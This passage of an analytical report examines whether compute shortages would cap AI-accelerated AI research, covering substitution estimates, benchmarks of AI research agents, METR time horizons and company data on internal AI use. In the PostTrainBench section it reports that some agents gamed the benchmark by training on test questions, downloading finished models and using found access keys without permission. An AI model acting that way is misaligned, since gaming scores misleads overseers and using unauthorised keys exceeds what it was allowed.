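Experiments appear to take up most of the research budget for compute, which would make a shortage of chips for them hard to fix. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10 percent of that budget at OpenAI in 2024, using press reports about documents that the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and about $1.8 billion on running models for its users. Epoch AI put the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced around that time, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, at roughly $500 million.

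Both figures are rough. The investor documents date from September 2024 and rely on projections for the last quarter. Part of the $5 billion is a research expense that OpenAI spread over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess that the period was two years.

Other companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock market filings of two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Experiments' share of the calculations performed is probably smaller than their share of spending, because chips often sit idle while researchers debug or wait between runs.

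The remaining 90 percent at OpenAI covered experiments, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never released. A large budget for experiments shows that they are valuable at today's mix of inputs, but it doesn't show how well more labour could replace them, which is what σ measures.

These figures fit poorly with Whitfill and Wu's ratio, which puts experimental compute at a third of training compute. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs. An error of the same proportion every year would drop out of the regression, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both estimates. Nobody has published a series that would show whether the ratio changed.

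The split between experiments and AI workers is even less certain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent. That OpenAI moved so much compute to agents suggests it found them more valuable than the compute's previous uses. But the agents may have been replacing programmers' time rather than experiments, so this also provides little evidence about σ.

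### Estimates of the returns to research effort

A low σ would also change the meaning of r, the returns to research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field and output by how quickly its algorithms became more efficient. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues based their projection of a tenfold speed-up on this work.

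The estimates are highly uncertain. The 90 percent credible interval for language models, the field with the highest estimate, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which progress would fade.

Counting papers also misses ideas that come from elsewhere. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses connections between layers inspired by computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill think that a measure including academic research would probably show slower growth in inputs, which would raise r. For output, they had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

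Chan and colleagues give another reason to think that estimates of r are too high. Companies were rapidly increasing their computing power throughout the period, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from larger training runs. With a fixed number of chips, r would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better tools for agents, and including these could raise r.

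Ho and Whitfill's second method measures inputs directly, using data on OpenAI since late 2022. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. After adjustments for research staff and shares, which raised the compute portion, Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds. With that weighting, combined inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96.

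None of these figures accounts for a shortage of compute after automation. If σ is 1, labour can partly make up for missing experiments, but with a weight of two thirds on compute, doubling labour alone raises research output by only 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill show that r must then be divided by three, which brings all their central estimates below the threshold of 1. The range from 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and even the top of the interval for language models barely exceeds 1. A rapid acceleration on fixed chips therefore requires a high r and either labour that substitutes well for compute or efficiency gains that also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

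This weight also changes the worked example. If compute has a weight of two thirds, ten times as much labour multiplies output by 1.4 at σ = 0.5 and by 3 at σ = 2. Cutting labour to a tenth reduces output to 25 percent of its starting level at σ = 0.5 and to 60 percent at σ = 2. Labour matters less in every case than in the original example, but cutting it still reduces output substantially.

### Whether experiments must grow with the models

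In a passage quoted in Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Epoch AI argued that if experiments and insight are complements, better software can speed up research only until compute runs short. Epoch AI also said that it knew of no good estimate of how complementary they are. The maximum speed-up depends heavily on this. In Davidson's example, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0.83, and unlimited superintelligent labour makes software progress about 30 times faster. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, it would only double the pace. Compute could therefore be a bottleneck in the economist's sense and still allow a very large acceleration.

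Other researchers assume in their forecasts that progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The model assumes that spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, which rules out an explosion from software alone. This assumption fits the record from 2019 to 2025, when compute and task length both grew at constant rates, but such steady trends cannot show what would happen if compute stopped growing while labour kept growing.

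Final training runs might also be the constraint. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that algorithms had improved much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the Gundlach figures as about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Many of the best ideas may therefore help only when a company has the chips to train a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of training compute. Capability would then stagnate however many agents were searching for improvements, so capping the number of agents would not slow progress.

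Another explanation for this pattern is that companies were building ever larger models, so they had good reason to look for ideas that worked at large scale. If chips became scarce, they could focus on methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do. Data could be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the start-up Mechanize among those who raise this possibility.

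The most common reply to the compute argument is that experiments can be small. Researchers already use results from small models to predict how large ones will perform. If a run a thousandth of the size of the final one is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out, however, that a fixed advantage leaves their conclusions unchanged, because a thousandth of the final run still takes more compute as final runs grow. Researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly achieve this, but they consider the question unsettled.

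More labour could also reduce the number of experiments a company needs, since researchers who choose and design experiments carefully waste fewer of them. AI may be suited to this because, according to Chan and colleagues, models are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

Agents can also write more efficient code, so that each experiment uses less compute. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. If such gains reduced the compute needed for agents and experiments at the same rate, labour and experiments would grow together on the same chips, and how well one could replace the other would matter little. Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments excludes this because it assumes that a company also uses any gain in efficiency to make its final run more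 powerful, so the number of experiments it can run at that scale stays the same.

A company does not have to keep making its largest training run bigger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. When the largest run shrinks, the same chips can run more experiments close to its size. The disagreement over whether compute or labour limits progress is therefore partly about strategy. Experiments will still need a lot of compute if companies must keep making their final runs larger to make progress, but agents have much more room to speed up research if companies can improve models of a constant size.

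Past progress is some evidence against a strong bottleneck in raw compute. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if compute and labour were strong complements, a shortage of one or the other should have stalled progress by now. The evidence against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments is weaker, because the number of those experiments has probably changed much less.

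METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, tentatively attributed most of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. If METR is right, the extreme case in which labour adds nothing without more experiments is unlikely. But Anthropic may also have had more compute for experiments. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

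### What random allocation would settle

Wages, staff, chips and training runs all grew together, so historical data will probably never separate their effects well. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomise labour as well.

A company could assign its teams to four groups, with the usual resources, more labour, more compute, or more of both. In the worked example with σ = 0.5, ten times as much labour multiplies a team's output by 1.8 if its compute stays the same and by 5.5 if its compute has already grown tenfold. With σ = 2, the multiples are 4.3 and 2.3. The company could therefore infer that σ is below 1 if extra compute raises the proportional gain from labour, and above 1 if extra compute lowers it. It could also give some teams far fewer agents than usual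 to measure directly how much their output falls.

The changes would have to be large. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 at σ = 0.5 and by 1.46 at σ = 2, and research output is too hard to measure for a company to tell these apart reliably. A company could easily give a team ten times as many AI agents, but not ten times as many experienced researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour because it is cheaper. An even cheaper option on their list is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But the managers would also have to tell apart two similar numbers, and they would have to do it by intuition.

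Such a trial would remove the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, because chance rather than market prices would determine each team's mix of inputs. But it would still measure individual teams rather than the whole company. Teams share code and results, so those with few resources would benefit from the others' discoveries, and the trial would understate the value of extra labour or compute.

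It would also use only one size of frontier model, so it could not show whether experiments must get larger as models do. To find that out, Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether algorithms that researchers find in small training runs also work in large ones. Testing this at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

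## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

A trial that randomised labour and compute inside an AI company would show how much research depends on each. Until a company runs one, the nearest substitute is a smaller test with a task, budget and comparison fixed in advance. These tests show which kinds of research AI can already do, and so which kinds people would have to do themselves if internal use were limited.

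### Speeding up code

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

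The test code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. Specialists have already worked hard on the code that companies use for their main models, and gains on that code are much smaller. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that Google's AlphaEvolve made one key part of the training software for Gemini models 23 percent faster. The human figure is also for a day's work at most, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

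The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, shows how AI has contributed to a problem that people had already worked on extensively. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Only four of the recent records had help from AI. Two of the AI contributions cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by merging two operations on the chip. Muon, a new method that people developed for adjusting a model's weights during training, cut it by 21 percent. Several companies have since used Muon to train very large models.

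### Research problems with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more open-ended test, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and closed 97 percent.

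The agents had more time than the humans. They worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people working a normal week, and used roughly $18,000 of compute. That may not matter to a company, since it can run many agents in parallel. A bigger concern for a company would be that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The debate over compute depends partly on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale, and in this case they predicted it poorly.

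*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank and colleagues, tests a larger piece of a company's work: post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, one H100 chip and ten hours, and may use any method without human help. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the final score averages results over four base models and seven tests of ability.

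The best agent scored 23.2 percent in an early version of the *PostTrainBench* paper and 27.9 percent in the version for the 2026 ICML conference. The official post-trained models from leading companies scored 51.1 percent, but the agents were limited to ten hours on one chip and the companies were not. Agents did better when they could aim at a single target. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89 percent on a test of using software tools, higher than the official version's score.

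Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading finished models instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A company that tells agents to raise a score therefore has to check how they raised it, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

Developers have since improved the results by giving agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems, including one that keeps a tree of its different attempts at preparing data and records what worked. RSI-Dojo supplies many post-training tasks, so that developers can train a model on records of agents doing them. Scores may rise partly because models have practised this kind of task, which does not necessarily make them better at other research.

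### Tasks that take people a week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a method for comparing models across many tasks, using human working time as a common scale. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

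Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and a year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, but by then METR was running out of hard tasks. It had recently enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

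*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The length of the tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows roughly tenfold a year.

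The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are nearly the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

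A week on METR's scale also represents less work than a week of an employee's time. The people METR hires start with no knowledge of the project, so people already working on it might finish much sooner. Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole. In company tests, OpenAI's models also do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Chan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's research debugging tests, GPT-6 fails some problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

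METR's best-known warning against inferring productivity from such scores came from a 2025 randomised trial that compared experienced developers' work with and without AI. Early-2025 models slowed the developers down by 19 percent, according to the summary in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, although the best of those models could already do tasks that took people more than an hour. METR followed the trial with new data, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as data on how AI accelerates developers. Because the 19 percent slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, it is weak evidence about current ones.

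### The apple-picking model

It may seem odd that AI can make one piece of code 52 times faster and another only 1 percent faster. Cunningham and Shetty explain such differences by comparing research to picking apples. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and an agent is a robot that picks quickly but cannot reach the high branches. Let h be the share of improvements within the agents' reach. People can reach all of them but work more slowly. If x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements within reach, then

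share left to find = h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h) e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Consider a hypothetical example, with spending measured in researcher-weeks (the cost of employing one researcher for a week). A researcher finds about a tenth of the remaining improvements each week, while for the same money, agents work ten times as fast but can reach only half of the improvements.

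| Spending (researcher-weeks) | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 20 | 50% | 86% | 91% |

At first the agents are three times as productive as the people, but they stall at 50 percent, and the people overtake them after seven weeks. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern in RE-Bench, a 2025 set of AI research tasks on which researchers compared people and agents over time.

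The best plan is to use agents first and switch to people once an extra dollar would find as many improvements whether spent on agents or people. In the example, the switch comes after spending the cost of 2.2 researcher-weeks on agents. By then, the agents have found 44 percent of the improvements, which would have taken a person about six weeks. Cunningham and Shetty propose measuring agents by the amount of human work that would have achieved the same gain. These amounts can't be added across runs, because the same agents would find only another 5 percent if the same sum were spent on them again.

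Their own estimates for March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied optimisation problem. One of their examples is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Over about two days, an agent tried around 700 changes to a small training program and found about 20 that helped, which together shortened training by about 11 percent. Most were changes to settings or similarly small edits, but Karpathy had not found them by hand.

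In the model, a limit on internal use causes a one-off delay, because people keep finding improvements at their usual rate without agents. In the example, people working alone would need just under four extra weeks to reach the 91 percent that the best mix reaches in 20 weeks. But each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones could not, and the company would miss each of those jumps.

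Suppose that a new model arrives every three months and does the equivalent of one month of human work on each problem. If one person works on a problem full time, the model speeds up progress by a third. If ten people work on it, the gain is only about 3 percent. Agents would then matter most for problems that nobody has had time to work on, and limiting their use would do little to slow work on the problems to which a company assigns the most people.

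A gain of 3 percent is far below the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic in October 2026. The agents of autumn 2026 could do more than those of March, and the model omits two other ways AI helps: it makes human researchers faster, and a human discovery can put new improvements within the agents' reach. The model also omits the shortage of compute for experiments, which would reduce the gains.

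Cunningham and Shetty extend the model to agents that improve their own successors. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many easy improvements remain. They expect more of these where trials are cheap, such as in the instructions and tools around a model, than in the initial large training run, where testing a change is slow and expensive.

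### Choosing what to work on

In nearly all these tests, people chose the problem and how to score it. This gave the models a quick, automatic way to check whether an attempt had worked, which is the condition that suits them best. Developers also train models most effectively on problems of this kind, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

Finding out whether a research direction works takes much longer. In autoresearch each trial took about five minutes, so the agent could fail hundreds of times. If every trial were a three-month training run, 700 of them would take 175 years one after another, and running them all at once would require 700 times as many chips as running one. A researcher at that scale has to judge which ideas are likely to work before testing them.

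Some of METR's newest tests require judgement. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar was presumably lower than usefulness. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

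Anthropic has tested how well models choose the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments from sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Claude Opus 4.5 over the researcher in 51 percent of cases in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview in 64 percent in April 2026.

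These results do not show that models have overtaken researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. The improvement still matters because much of research consists of choosing the next step in an investigation. But choices about which investigation to start are harder to judge, because the results may take months and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced.

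Anthropic argues that this gap may matter less than it seems. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI that only carries out other people's ideas could still do much of the work that moves the field forward. The speedrun is a partial counterexample, since Muon saved far more than either of the two AI patches. But many of the speedrun's other records came from techniques that people borrowed from elsewhere.

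A limit on internal use would therefore mainly remove AI help with programming, optimisation, debugging and experiments with a clear goal. People can do this work themselves, but they would have less time for the decisions that AI handles badly. The limit could slow a company a great deal even if its agents had no judgement, provided that the company had enough chips to run the extra projects and that checking the agents' work did not use up the time saved.

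## Company records and staff surveys of internal AI use

Controlled tests show what models can do with a set task, but not how much work companies give them. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal about this in 2026, and their figures leave little doubt that internal use is large and growing quickly. The figures are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because most of them measure activity, such as code written or hours run, and the rest depend on how staff judge their own productivity.

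### How much OpenAI's agents work

According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months.

The ratio measures running time, not output. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, it means 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, including time from agents that other agents start. Three agents that spend a day failing to fix the same bug add three workdays to the total. But agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a successful hour of agent time may produce more than an hour of human work.

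OpenAI also reports how much AI each researcher uses, valued at the prices outside customers pay. The median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth of users each use more than $7,000. The average is therefore at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 a year over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, since its prices include a margin. An outsider would need to know that cost, the number of researchers and the total research budget to calculate the research inference share.

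OpenAI reportedly announced in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold. This figure is even harder to interpret, because the share could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. In the invented company with 50,000 research chips, the agents would end up with 500 chips in the first case and 25,000 in the second. A rule that took away nine tenths of the agents' chips would free 450 or 22,500. OpenAI's September report does not include a level that would show which case is closer.

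According to the report, agents were doing more of every kind of work in August than in January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but they still did very little high-level planning. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that agents have taken over work that used to take up people's time, which a count of agent hours wouldn't reveal.

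Agents still need a lot of human guidance. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of delegated tasks, and counted only tasks with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had intervened at least once. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work, so the figure doesn't measure how much time the agents saved.

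OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. The company notes that its compute grew significantly over the same period, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI concludes that it has built an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The company does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as the individual measures.

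### Code and tasks at Anthropic

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

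Google has published a similar figure, with AI generating half of its new code, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI. The two companies may count code differently, so the percentages do not show which of them relies on AI more. AI may also save little labour even if it writes a high percentage of the code, because it may write the easy parts or people may spend a long time checking its work.

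In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure that grades research tasks instead of counting code. It found that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). On the Epoch AI scale of 0 to 5 that Anthropic used, "leads" is level 4, at which AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. The figure was below 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

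To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so Anthropic's model was grading its own contribution. Work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation about which project to drop, may be missing, and people probably do more of this work than models do.

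The underlying change may also have been less sudden than the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent suggests. If many tasks were already just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them to level 4 at once.

The formula for the maximum speed-up, 1/(1−f), does not apply to the 26 percent figure. It assumes that Claude does that share of the work with no human effort and gives no other help, in which case research could go at most 1.35 times as fast. People still supervise this work, which lowers the gain, and AI also helps with most of the rest, which raises it.

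Outsiders know less about other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information about their internal AI use and trends in the pace of progress for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the companies could redact or anonymise this information before publication, and could withdraw without METR announcing it. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between them.

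### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain is the median answer from a March 2026 survey of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

A survey by METR (2026) found lower numbers. Respondents reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. In answers to identically worded questions, they estimated the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

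The two surveys disagree less than it seems, because they measured different things. METR's respondents also said that they worked 3 times as fast, which is fairly close to Anthropic's 4. METR expects gains in speed to exceed gains in value, because people use cheap labour for work that was not worth doing before. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer to spend that long on the fixes, so they were worth much less to it than the engineer's time. Anthropic tried to exclude such extra work in its question, but respondents may have found it hard to imagine what they would have done without AI.

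People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. The best-known reason to doubt their estimates is METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was a problem. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR had reservations about its own survey too, partly because METR staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

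Surveys can also overstate the gain from AI, because enthusiasts may be more willing to respond and some surveys seek them out. A forum post by wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users with a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3, so a few very high answers had pulled up the average. Trials can understate the gain. METR found that some developers stayed out of its later experiments or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helped these people and tasks most, the measured gain was too low.

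One solution is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which people with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had AI, the 1.8-fold difference measures the benefit of a better model rather than the benefit of having AI at all. That is closer to what a company would lose if it could use only older models internally.

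### What eight times the code implies

Code output gives another estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own work. In a July note, METR (2026) asked what an eightfold increase in code would mean for a researcher who used to spend half the day coding. Let β be the share of time spent on code before AI and M the increase in code. If coding and other work have an elasticity of substitution of 1, the increase in total output is

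M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

METR found similar results with other elasticities, about 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 2.9 at 2. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, coding has to become much faster before a researcher wants eight times as much code, but the extra code adds little. If they are easy to substitute, a researcher moves more hours into coding, so a smaller improvement in coding speed is enough to produce eight times the code. These two effects roughly cancel out.

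The answer is more sensitive to the other inputs. For someone who spent only a quarter of the day coding, the gain would be 1.7 times. If AI-written code is wordier and needs two lines where one was enough before, the real increase in code is fourfold and the half-time coder's gain is 2 times. On the other hand, METR assumed that AI helped only with code, and OpenAI's records show that agents also troubleshoot and monitor runs. A gain of two to three times for the first half of 2026 therefore seems easier to defend than the survey's figure of 4.

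Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a true fourfold productivity gain as very unlikely with the models Anthropic had at the time. A gain that large would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having AI and having technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no AI.

### Whether models are improving faster

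If internal use of AI speeds up research, better models should eventually arrive sooner. A July note by METR (2026) lists two drawbacks of using the pace of model improvement as evidence of such a speedup. The measure lags behind the research, because a gain in capability is visible only once a model has it. Attributing an acceleration to AI also requires estimating how much human researchers and larger training runs contributed.

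Even detecting an acceleration is difficult because capability scores are imprecise. Epoch AI compares how well several curves fit measures of capability, including a straight line, a line whose slope can change and curves that bend upwards. In its index, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, with an uncertainty range from 129.9 to 138.7. That range is wider than the seven points by which the best models without special training in step-by-step reasoning improved between May 2024 and February 2025, so a few months of faster progress could easily go undetected.

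Public models alone do not clearly show a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one can argue from them that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers whether Mythos was simply a larger model, which is another possible explanation for a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump because they continue the faster trend.

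According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. It was less confident of this than it had been a few months earlier, because models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it found a value above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

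METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the most detailed outside check so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their public analysis relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

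When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The index may have scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was. The difference could also arise because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, or because it really did speed up more than others. A trend that dated old models by their release and new ones by their first internal use would also show a false acceleration.

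The evidence that AI is causing the acceleration is harder to check. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its reasons are mostly in the redacted material, which Anthropic withheld to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Lorica notes that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where models do best.

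The 80 percent figure allows a rough estimate of what a strict limit would do. If the causes add up, Anthropic without AI would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of today's 2 times, a slowdown of about 40 percent. METR did not make this calculation, and its central figure could be far off. With an acceleration of 1.3 instead of 2, the same method gives a slowdown of only 18 percent.

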